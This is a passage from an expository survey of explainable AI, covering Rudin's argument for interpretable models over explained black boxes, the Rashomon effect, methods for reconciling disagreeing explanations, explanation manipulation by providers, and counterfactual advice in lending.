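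People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72% for the two-sided argument and 57% for the full trace. But a different model wrote the one-sided argument after the first model had answered, so it could not have been a record of how the first model reached its answer. A study that only asked people which explanation was most helpful would have picked the one-sided argument, even though people accepted the most wrong answers with it.

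Whether people can check an explanation for themselves seems to matter a great deal. Reingold and colleagues cite maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations did reduce overreliance. An explanation of a maze can show a path that anyone can follow to see whether it works, but people have no similar way to check a highlighted word in a hotel review.

Contradictions can also give people a reason to check an answer. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which language models' explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. These inconsistencies were not necessarily between repeated runs. But if people also treat disagreement between runs as a warning sign, a developer who makes an unreliable model's explanations more consistent could make its users worse at noticing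 its mistakes.

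## Rudin's case for interpretable models instead of explained black boxes

People often can't tell a good explanation of a black box from a bad one. One remedy is to replace black boxes with models that people can read directly. Rudin argues for this in high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, loans and medical treatment. She gives five reasons, none of which requires explanations to be unique.

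### Five objections to explained black boxes

Rudin says the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, the usual reason for accepting a black box, is often a myth. When the data consist of meaningful features such as age or number of past arrests, she says, neural networks usually predict no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. As an example of the belief in this trade-off, she gives a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no numbers on its axes and isn't based on data.

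She also argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, people could use the simpler model instead.

Even a close imitation of a black box may rely on different features, as in the earlier example of race and re-arrest. Rudin suspects that this misled the news organisation ProPublica when it analysed COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found a significant coefficient for race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to depend nonlinearly on age, and Rudin and Carlson (2019) write in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that the evidence for ProPublica's claim disappears once the analysis allows for this.

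An explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute. The maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

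Rudin also objects that judges often know things that are not in the database, and they can't tell how far to adjust a black box's score to allow for them. For instance, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Her last objection is that a complicated procedure makes mistakes more likely, because staff have to enter more data and developers have to debug both the black box and the model that explains it.

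### The evidence from courts, credit and manholes

Rudin's best-known piece of evidence is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

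For everyone else, the list predicts no arrest. A program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found these rules by minimising

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take too long, so the program uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

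Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, had similar rates of true and false positives on those data. Anyone can also read the list and object to its rules. For example, it predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record, but not for a 24-year-old man with three prior offences.

This comparison provides little evidence about complicated models, because COMPAS may not be one. Rudin says experts designed it without machine learning, and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The result suggests that courts could replace a secret formula without losing accuracy. Rudin supports the broader claim with other studies of reoffending, in which interpretable models did about as well as standard machine learning.

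Credit scoring provides a better test. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven types of model on the same data. Average accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest to 73.8% for the interpretable model, with 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network. Results varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the interpretable model's lead means little, but there is no sign that complexity helped. A single decision tree with seven endpoints was about 72% accurate.

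*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* describes a similar, much earlier observation from FICO. In a 2001 comment, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores there, reported that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

Rudin's third case comes from New York's electrical grid, where in 2007 her team began predicting manhole fires and explosions. The data included repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records from the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the methods' performance differed by at most 1%. But the power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

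This shows that feedback from experts can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Rudin describes no parallel project that tried an explained black box, so it doesn't show that one would have failed to get such feedback. She even grants that explanations can expose faults of this kind. One neural network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which describes the equipment and not the patient. Rudin says either an interpretable model or an explained one would have revealed this.

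### How many forms contain an error?

Typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS forms, and Rudin and Carlson say that they have led to denials of parole in some high-profile cases. Rudin calculates that if staff make errors in 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. In fact, if a form has 130 entries and errors are independent, about 73% of forms would contain an error, since the chance of having none is $0.99^{130}$, or about 27%.

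The 1% is an assumption, however, and errors may not be independent. If a few careless people make most of the errors, fewer forms will have any, but those forms will have more errors each. Many errors also won't change the decision.

The rule list needs only age, sex and number of prior offences, so at the same error rate, about 3% of its forms would contain a mistake. But each mistake could matter more. Typing 4 prior offences instead of 3 for a 30-year-old changes the prediction from no arrest to arrest.

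This is an objection to long forms. An interpretable points score with 130 entries would have just as many typing errors, although a defendant could check the entries and the sum.

### An independent test of accuracy and understanding

Most of this evidence comes from Rudin and her collaborators. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested accuracy and understanding on two public datasets. One task was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could offer them tutoring. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

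They assumed that the school could tutor only a quarter of its cases and the assessors could inspect only a quarter of theirs, so they measured precision as well as accuracy. Precision here is the share of correct picks among the quarter of cases that the model scores highest.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | XGBoost (black box) | 0.89 | 0.77 |
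| Students | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Students | Decision tree | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Houses | XGBoost (black box) | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Houses | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Houses | Decision tree | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Logistic regression nearly matched the black box on accuracy in both tasks, as Rudin would expect. But with the black box, 85 of every 100 houses the assessors inspected would be correct picks, compared with 78 for the best interpretable model. Rudin would probably reply that better interpretable methods exist. She and her colleagues say older tree-building programs rarely find the best trees, and they recommend newer ones that search for the best tree as a whole. The newer programs may well close the gap, but someone would have to test them on these houses.

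Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the interpretable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property, and each person used one black box and one interpretable model. The black box was a random forest, with or without SHAP scores. The interpretable model was either a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram. Participants predicted the model's output for one student or house, then named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

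Participants did about equally well with both kinds of model but found the interpretable ones more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree often named the feature at the top as the most important, whether or not it was.

So showing people a formula does not guarantee that they will understand the model. But the test was brief: each person did each task once per model, and the whole survey took around ten minutes. Everyone also saw a summary of which features mattered most to the model, even with the black box. The question about the most important feature confused some participants, who thought it was about the particular student or house they were shown. The study measured whether people could anticipate a model's output, which is only part of what Rudin wants from interpretable models. A lawyer contesting a decision would have more time and a stronger reason to work through a formula,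 while a random forest would not give them a short calculation to follow.

### Two policy proposals

Rudin's stronger proposal is that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. She suggests that selling a black box in that situation could count as false advertising. Companies would find it hard to charge for predictions that anyone can make from a published formula, so she proposes paying developers a lump sum. She accepts that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from doing useful work.

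Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. The public could then judge whether any gain in accuracy is worth the loss of clarity.

Both proposals require someone to choose a measure of performance and decide how large a difference to ignore. In the housing example, the black box led the best interpretable model by one point on accuracy and seven points on precision. A regulator who ignored differences of up to two points would ban the black box based on accuracy but allow it based on precision.

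A company that wants to keep its black box also has little reason to look hard for an interpretable alternative. Rudin complains that researchers tune rival methods poorly to make their own look better, and companies could do the same. She hopes the risk of criticism would discourage this, but outsiders would need the data to show that a better interpretable model exists.

In their 2024 paper, Rudin and colleagues propose making interpretable models the default for many high-stakes decisions. They allow exceptions when a model is always right, nobody needs a reason, or an interpretable model is impractical to build.

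Babic and Cohen (2023) also reject post-hoc explanations, which they call fool's gold, but they think interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, including in medicine. They would rather people faced that trade-off openly. So the objection to post-hoc explanations doesn't depend on interpretable models being as accurate as black boxes. If an interpretable model would miss more tumours, a hospital could use the black box and admit that it can't explain that model's predictions.

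### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong holds for the kind of explanation she defines, a second model used in place of the first. But many explanations cover only part of what a model does, and these can be completely accurate without making the model redundant. The lender in the earlier example approves applicants with an income of at least £50,000 or a debt of at most £10,000. Suppose the lender tells a refused applicant who earns £45,000 that earning £5,000 more would have been enough. That statement is exactly true of the lender's model, but it doesn't contain enough information to decide the next application.

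Rudin accepts partial explanations when they come from interpretable models. She imagines a lender whose model is a long list of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. Even if the list has hundreds of conditions, a refused applicant needs to see only the one they met, such as having a recent late payment and a high share of accounts with late payments. This explanation is as partial as the statement about income. If it is acceptable, then explanations of black boxes can't be wrong just because they are partial.

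The important difference is how easily people can check the explanation. The applicant can find the condition in the lender's list and compare it with her record. If the model is a neural network, the claim that those two facts guarantee a refusal must hold for every possible combination of the other features, so testing it may take a lot of computation.

Rudin and Carlson make the argument more cautiously. They say that explanations can't *fully* capture how a black box reached a decision, which is true of any partial statement. They also say explanations are sometimes useful, for example when one shows that a network misclassified an object because it was using a different part of the image.

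Rudin argues that if an explanation model agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. She concludes that people can't trust the explanations, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

The first part of this argument doesn't always hold, because people can often find out which cases make up the 10%. The lender can run both models on an applicant and withhold the explanation if their decisions differ. The models can still reach the same decision for different reasons, but an agreement rate doesn't measure that problem.

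An average of 90% can also hide serious failures. The explanation model might agree with the black box for every applicant in a group that makes up 80% of the total, but for only half of the others. Someone in the smaller group would have good reason to distrust her explanation. This supports Rudin's caution, but it also means trust should depend on the case.

Distrusting the explanation also doesn't have to mean distrusting the black box. If a black box is right about 95% of new cases, a poor explanation doesn't make it less accurate. But distrust of the black box does follow for people whose only reason to trust it is the explanation, as may be true of a judge who has never seen any test results.

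Rudin objects to explanations that are wrong 10% of the time but recommends credit models that are wrong 26% of the time. These positions are consistent because errors in explaining a decision are easier to avoid and less excusable than errors in predicting repayment. Nobody can predict perfectly who will repay a loan, whereas the lender's computer has a complete record of how it reached its decision.

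### Explanations as idealisations

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post-hoc methods even when their explanations are partly false. He calls the view he opposes the rationalisation objection, and sets it out as an argument:

1. The explanation computes a different function from the black box.
2. It is not perfectly faithful to the black box.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably doesn't provide much understanding.

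Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientists often learn from inaccurate models. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as if they took up negligible space and never attracted one another. Yet it predicts pressure well under many conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better.

Fleisher looks for three signs that a misleading assumption is a useful idealisation. The assumption may make the model simple enough to follow, show which factors make no difference, or leave out some real influences so that people can concentrate on others. He argues that LIME's linear models can have these features. Sullivan (2024) also answers Rudin in *SIDEs*, pointing out that the natural sciences routinely use deliberate distortions.

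This is a good reply to the claim that an imperfect explanation can't teach anything. But physicists know when the gas law will fail, and can switch to a more accurate equation. LIME's users rarely have such guidance. Its linear model may hold for small changes in income but fail for slightly larger ones, and its scores don't show where the model starts to fail. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which also replies to Rudin, argues that researchers should test these methods systematically and set limits on their use. Without those tests and limits, it is hard to tell whether a given explanation is an idealisation or a mistake.

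Fleisher's defence also works better for engineers than for people affected by a model's decisions. He says that people who lose a loan, a job or their freedom are owed the true reasons for the decision. A lender that blames low income when something else drove the decision has failed the applicant. An approximate explanation can help an engineer explore a model, but it may give an applicant a false reason.

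Some critics make a stronger claim than Rudin does. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), they hold that any match between an explanation and the black box's reasoning is a matter of chance. That seems exaggerated, since LIME at least aims to match the black box's predictions, although nothing guarantees that LIME's model calculates them the same way.

### Why many good models make a simple one likely

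Rudin argues that accurate interpretable models exist because many different models fit the data about equally well. If this group of models, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes at least one simple model. Her case therefore doesn't require there to be one correct model or explanation.

Rudin and colleagues give a mathematical version. They assume that every complicated model has a simple one within distance $\delta$ of it. They pack the Rashomon set with non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$. Each ball contains a simple model, so there are at least as many good simple models as balls.

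Models can be pictured roughly as points on a line, with a simple one at every whole number, so that every model is within 0.5 of a simple one. If the good models run only from 2.3 to 2.6, none of them is simple. If they run from 2.3 to 6.3, four intervals of length 1 fit in that range, and it contains four simple models, at 3, 4, 5 and 6.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that good models have simple neighbours. Rudin and colleagues support this assumption by noting that decision trees can approximate any function, but a close approximation may need so many branches that nobody could read it. The proof shows that models from the simpler class exist, but people still have to judge whether those models are simple enough.

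They also explain why noisy data should favour simple models. Suppose repayment depends partly on luck, so that two identical borrowers can have different outcomes. Measured error then varies more between samples, and complicated models tend to fit the luck in the training data and do worse on new borrowers. An analyst who notices this will switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share will perform almost as well as the best one. This can happen even if the process behind repayment is complicated, because there is too much noise to learn the complications.

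The same reasoning shows why replacing a black box can be easier than explaining it. Rudin and colleagues accept that imitating a model already in use generally involves a trade-off. That model's outputs contain no noise, so the simpler model has to reproduce every variation in them. A replacement only has to predict the noisy outcomes as well as the black box does.

A lender could therefore switch to an interpretable model without losing accuracy and still refuse many people it would have approved before. Two models that are each right about 72% of borrowers could disagree about as many as 56% of them, if they were never wrong about the same borrower.

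The argument is weaker for images and language. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little of the noise that favours simple models. In the 2025 paper on Breiman, Rudin accepts that extremely complicated neural networks dominate both fields. Her earlier paper offered a different approach to images, a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. It might match the head and throat to those of known clay-coloured sparrows, then add up the similarities. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. The comparisons are part of the network's calculation, but a viewer can't follow how it computes the similarity between two heads.

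### Instability as an advantage

Rudin calls it an advantage that decision trees can change when retrained. If many trees are equally accurate, experts can choose the one that makes the most sense to them, or add requirements without losing accuracy. Someone who expects uniqueness to bring stability, and stability to bring trust, should instead see this instability as a serious fault.

By 2024, Rudin's group had programs that could find every good model of certain kinds. One listed the 1,365 best small decision trees for the COMPAS data, and another let people browse them. People can search such a list for models that meet their requirements, without training new ones. Doctors might insist that predicted risk never falls as a symptom gets worse, or a court might look for the tree with the smallest difference in error rates between groups.

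The FICO data show how much the choice matters. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's error, or loss, rose. A larger rise means the model relies more on that feature.

| Model | Test accuracy | Rise for outside risk estimate | Rise for recent credit inquiries | Rise for share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
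| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The last two models are both fairly readable. A lender using logistic regression would probably tell an applicant who had used most of her credit limit that this counted against her. The additive model barely uses that feature, so a lender using it would give her a different reason, though both lenders could be describing their models faithfully.

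Rudin can accept this because she doesn't treat a predictive model as an account of what causes people to default or reoffend. She points out that past crimes help predict future crimes without causing them. For research into causes, the 2024 paper recommends measuring a feature's importance across all the good models, not just one, and across resampled versions of the data.

But people with something to hide can also use this freedom to choose. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues against post-hoc methods on the grounds that explanations are not unique, a premise Rudin doesn't rely on. Many explanations fit one decision, so a lender can pick whichever suits it, and nobody will be able to tell. Hancox-Li's worry about organisations picking the model with the most acceptable explanation applies to interpretable models too.

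A lender that picks a convenient post-hoc explanation can keep making the same decisions for the same hidden reasons, but one that picks a convenient interpretable model has to make its decisions with that model. An applicant whose income and debt meet the model's rule can then hold the lender to it. This protection lasts only until the lender changes the model, and retraining can change interpretable models too.

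### Language models built to be interpretable

Language models are a hard case for Rudin because they are extremely complicated, and the argument from noise gives little reason to expect that a simple model could replace them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes an attempt by Guide Labs to build part of the explanation into Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters.

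The team first built a library of 33,732 concepts, such as "state elections" or "sarcasm", and used another model to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. They then added a layer just before Steerling-8B's output that represents its internal state in terms of these concepts. The score for each possible next word is exactly

$$\text{score} = \text{sum of the concepts' contributions} + \text{remainder}$$

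Suppose the score for "ballot" is 5, with 3 from "state elections", 1 from "formal tone" and a remainder of 1. Removing "state elections" from this layer would lower the score to 2. The explanation predicts this effect exactly because the contributions are part of the model's calculation, not estimates made afterwards.

The team also trained the model on text with some words hidden, so when a user hides a word to see how much it mattered, the model gets a kind of input it was trained on. Many post-hoc methods instead test a model on inputs unlike any in its training data.

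Adding the concept layer seems to reduce performance only modestly. In experiments that compared models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power, the loss was small and did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The experiments are better evidence of how much interpretability reduces performance, because the comparison with other open models also reflects the difference in training.

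A concept's contribution can be faithful even when the concept's name is misleading. In the paper's example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, so users would not know from the label everything the concept represents.

Nine annotators checked 100 of the concepts by looking at lists of words associated with each one, without seeing the labels. They reported a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27% and little or none in 17%. In a second test, covering 34 concepts, people rated the library's labels about as highly as labels written by other people, and much higher than deliberately wrong ones. The labels therefore seem reasonable where there is a clear idea to name, but some concepts may not have one.

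Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand all of Steerling-8B. A user can see that "state elections" raised the score for "ballot", but the layers that detected "state elections" are still an ordinary neural network. By Rudin's standard, the model is far from a rule list that someone could follow from start to finish.

The paper also says that a shared concept library addresses explanation multiplicity, because explanations from every training run have to use the same concepts. This removes one source of disagreement, since separately trained sparse autoencoders often don't share a list of features. But "state elections" could still contribute differently to the same prediction in two runs, and each explanation would be faithful to its own model, as with the two readable credit models.

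## What an explanation method should do when several explanations fit

Many interpretable models may fit the data equally well, so replacing a black box with one of them does not settle which explanation people should get. A lender that keeps its black box also has to choose an explainer and its settings. It could average the candidate explanations, train the model so that explainers agree, or report only what the explanations have in common.

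### Averaging over models

In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023), Ley, Tang and colleagues tested ensembles, which average the outputs of several models to make one prediction. For each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They built 50 ensembles from separate groups of these networks and measured how often each pair's explanations for the same person had the same top five features with the same signs.

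They also tried two ways of getting more variety from a few trained networks. One adds small random changes to a network's weights. The other finds a path of nearly equal error between two networks and takes more networks from that path. The table shows the results for a version of SHAP.

| Dataset | Single networks | Ensembles of four | Ensembles of four with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (the FICO data) | 18% | 39% | 55% |
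| German Credit | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Adult Income | 63% | 75% | 81% |
| Default Credit | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 39% | 60% | 62% |

Larger ensembles gave more consistent explanations. With gradient explanations on Give Me Some Credit, the median person's chance of getting the same top five rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ordinary ensembles of 20. Ensembling also improved test accuracy, but the lender has to train several networks and run all of them for every applicant. All the networks for a dataset used the same settings, so the experiment does not show whether ensembling would help with the larger disagreements that Brunet and colleagues found between different types of model.

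Whether an averaged explanation is true depends on what the lender deploys. The lender in the earlier example used $1.5L - 0.5T$ in January and $-0.5L + 1.5T$ in March, where $L$ is the number of credit lines and $T$ the total credit limit. The average of the two models is $0.5L + 0.5T$. If the lender deploys that average, it can truthfully tell an applicant with $L = T = 1$ that both features counted against her. If it keeps the January model and averages only the explanations, it will tell her the same thing, but her credit limit actually counted in her favour. (DASH has a similar limitation.)

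An average of several explanations can also hide that they fall into distinct groups. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) recommends checking that the explanations cluster around a single one before averaging them. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends publishing a measure of spread with any average, such as how often each feature ranks among the top few. It also recommends treating as uncertain any case where good models disagree substantially.

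These checks may not need many models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small sets of models gave good estimates of how much predictions vary, provided the models differed in both their training data and their parameters. In one test, a small set gave a result close to that from about two million decision trees. But these results are for predictions, and models that make the same predictions can still have different explanations.

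### Training explainers to agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the model instead. They trained neural networks to minimise

$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{disagreement between two explainers}$$

The two explainers were the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and the disagreement term compared both their scores and their rankings. With $\lambda = 0.5$ on a California housing dataset, the share of feature pairs that the two explainers ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although neither was used in training. On a dataset about electricity prices, raising agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

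Schwarzschild and colleagues had no correct explanations for comparison, so they added columns of random numbers to the data and checked whether explainers ranked those columns highly. On the electricity data, LIME put a random column in its top five for 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with consensus training. For SmoothGrad on a bank marketing dataset, the figure fell from 43.1% to less than 1%.

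This test shows that the explainers did not agree by producing nonsense, but it is a weak test of whether they are right, because an explainer that swapped the scores for income and debt would also pass.

It is also unclear why these two explainers should agree. Like the plain gradient and Gradient×Input, they measure different things, so their scores can differ and both be correct, even in a linear model. This may be why agreement hardly improved when Schwarzschild and colleagues made networks more linear in another way, by penalizing large weights. They did not test whether consensus training helps people judge models better.

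### Reporting only what good models share

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose keeping only the statements on which all good models agree. Suppose three equally accurate models give an applicant's features these importance scores:

| Model | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.47** | **0.33** | **0.20** |

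All three models rank income above age, but model 1 ranks debt first and model 3 ranks it last. A partial ranking therefore places income above age and leaves debt's position open. The averages suggest a clear order of income, debt, age, which hides this disagreement.

Laberge and colleagues prove that every relation in their partial rankings also holds in the rankings that two existing averaging methods produce. Their method therefore removes doubtful claims without adding any that contradict the averages. In one example, they trained five neural networks on artificial data in which two features were equally important by design. Averaging ranked one above the other, but the second most accurate network ranked them in the reverse order. A partial ranking leaves that pair undecided but still puts both features above the other two.

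Requiring all good models to agree is a strict rule, and how much of an explanation it leaves depends on how many models count as good. Agreement is also hard to establish. Laberge and colleagues can work with the whole set of good models for linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests. For other types, someone has to train a sample of models and may miss those that disagree. If 5% of good models rank two features in the opposite order from the rest, a random sample of 25 models has a 28% chance of containing none of them.

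Uncertainty sets give a range of scores instead of an order. In *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023), the aim is a range that has, say, a 95% chance of containing the score that the best possible model would give. The paper describes three procedures:

- The frequentist procedure uses learning theory to work out how far the best possible model could fall short of the best fit on a sample of this size. It then looks for the lowest and highest scores among all models within that margin.
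- The Bayesian procedure starts from a prior, which assigns probabilities to models before anyone sees the data. It updates the prior with the data, samples models from the result and takes the middle 95% of their scores.
- The conformal procedure draws models from the prior, generates artificial outcomes from each and trains a new model on them. It records how far each new model's score is from the known true one, and uses the distance that covers 95% of these trials as a margin around the real score.

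Marx and colleagues tested the procedures on artificial data with three features, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They also tested a naive range based on fitting 100 models.

| Method | Ranges containing the true score | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 0.25 |
| Frequentist | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

The naive result shows that an average published with its spread can mislead. The fitted models were linear, with a penalty on large weights that tends to divide credit between correlated features in much the same way each time, so they probably all made similar errors.

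The Bayesian range depends on a good prior. When the prior had the wrong mean, only 75% of the Bayesian ranges contained the true score, compared with 99% for the conformal method. On real data, the conformal method trained 100 extra networks per dataset. It clearly showed that engine displacement, horsepower and weight were important in a dataset on cars' fuel economy. For a protein dataset, its ranges were too wide to support a useful ranking.

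Uncertainty sets and partial rankings suit researchers who want to learn about the world from a model, but they don't show a loan applicant why the deployed model rejected her. A lender could give her the reasons for that model's decision and point out which ones hold across nearly all good models, so that she knows which are likely to still apply after the model is retrained.

### Stating the question first

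*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes reporting rules for research on a network's internal workings. Researchers should say which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, what questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they would accept and how they measure error. They should then report the error of their best explanation and how much the result varies with seeds, data and settings. They should also say whether other explanations do equally well and, if so, report all of them.

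In the earlier network where $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, researchers who had looked only at normal use would have to report three circuits: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together. Further tests, such as forcing $A$ to 1, can reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly but never increase it. Researchers can also get a unique answer by considering fewer candidates. If they consider only circuits without $B$, then only $A$ alone fits, but it is unique only because they excluded $B$. The rules allow such restrictions as long as researchers tell readers about them.

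An explanation method should also claim only what its evidence supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for language models that refuse some requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a model's internal activity, that activity contains information about refusal. To show that the activity affects refusal, researchers have to change it and see whether the refusals change. Even if they do, other mechanisms may also be involved.

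The last rule is to repeat the analysis on networks with randomised weights, or on another suitable control. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of randomised networks}}$$

With 20 randomised networks, $p$ is 1/21 (about 0.048) if none of them matches the real one and 3/21 (about 0.14) if two do.

An experiment on Pythia-160M shows why this is a better comparison than random guessing. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the model's internal activity when it read their names. They achieved an $R^2$ of about 0.45 (where 1 is perfect) from the representations of the words alone, before any later layer had processed them. With those representations kept but the later layers randomised, probes on the final layer still achieved about 0.38. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly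 better than that, so those layers had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

These checks take fairly little compute because they don't require retraining the model, and some need only one extra run of the network. But beating a randomised network rules out only one alternative, so two rival circuits could both pass.

### When the provider gains from the choice

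Reporting rules do not stop someone from trying many models and publishing the one with the most convenient explanation. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) call this practice X-hacking and tested how easy it is on 23 datasets. They trained a random forest with default settings on each dataset and noted which feature had the highest SHAP importance. A program then searched for a model with comparable or better accuracy in which that feature was not in the top three. It found one within an hour for 15 datasets, 14 of them in under six minutes.

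A default random forest is fairly easy to match, so the program might have failed more often if it had needed to match the best available model. It also can't easily demote a feature that contains information no other feature has. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice. They suggest that reviewers could detect it by training many models themselves and checking whether the published explanation is an outlier. They also suggest that analysts register their plans in advance, in enough detail to cover the models and settings they might try.

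Providers can also choose an explanation that suits them without changing the model. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, lists three ways to do this: switch explainers, change an explainer's settings, or choose among the different answers that one explainer gives. It shows that a provider could get any feature into one refused credit applicant's explanation by switching between counterfactual programs. One popular program, DiCE, lets the user list the features it may mention. If a lender leaves sex off the list, the explanations will never reveal that sex made a difference.

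Hiding discrimination is only one possible motive for choosing one explanation over another. An employer could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that knowing Python would have got her an interview, then show her an advertisement for a Python course. A lender could give easy advice to the customers it wants and equally true but more difficult advice to the rest.

In the short term, Goethals and colleagues want regulators to make providers disclose their explanation method and settings. In the longer term, they want independent audits and public agreement on which method to use in each situation.

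A lender should fix the explainer, background data, distance measure and number of runs before it sees any applicants, and keep records that let an auditor repeat the calculation. Disclosure after the fact would not be enough, because it need not reveal how many attempts the lender made. If a convenient reason ranks first in 20% of runs, a lender that runs its explainer ten times has an 89% chance of getting that reason at least once. Fixing these choices in advance would, however, prevent the lender from switching to a better method for an unusual applicant without changing the rule for everyone.

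### Advice that people can use

Even an honest lender has to choose which explanation to give. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) distinguishes explanations that justify a decision from those that help someone get a different one. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs to know what counted most against her, even if she can't change it, while one who wants to reapply needs to know what she can change most easily. If the lender tells her only the easiest changes, she may not learn that the decision depended mainly on something like race.

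Even when an explanation is meant to help someone reapply, the choice of advice depends on assumptions about people's lives. One lender's model might treat an extra year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income and another's as equivalent to $10,000, only because their training data differ. The lenders could then recommend different changes to the same applicant. If she changes jobs to raise her income, her length of employment drops to zero, and she may be refused again because nobody told her it mattered.

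Lenders could avoid some of these guesses by offering several options and letting applicants choose, as Fokkema and colleagues also suggest. But Barocas and colleagues warn that each additional option reveals more of the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

A lender could guard against the effects of retraining by testing its advice on several retrained models before sending it. The earlier advice to reduce credit lines and credit limit together would have passed such a test. Wachter and colleagues go further and propose that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, which the lender must keep even if its model has changed. Lenders would then sometimes have to approve people whom their newer models classify as too risky.

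### What the law requires

The main EU and US duties to explain individual decisions require the reasons to be true, but not to be unique or stable.

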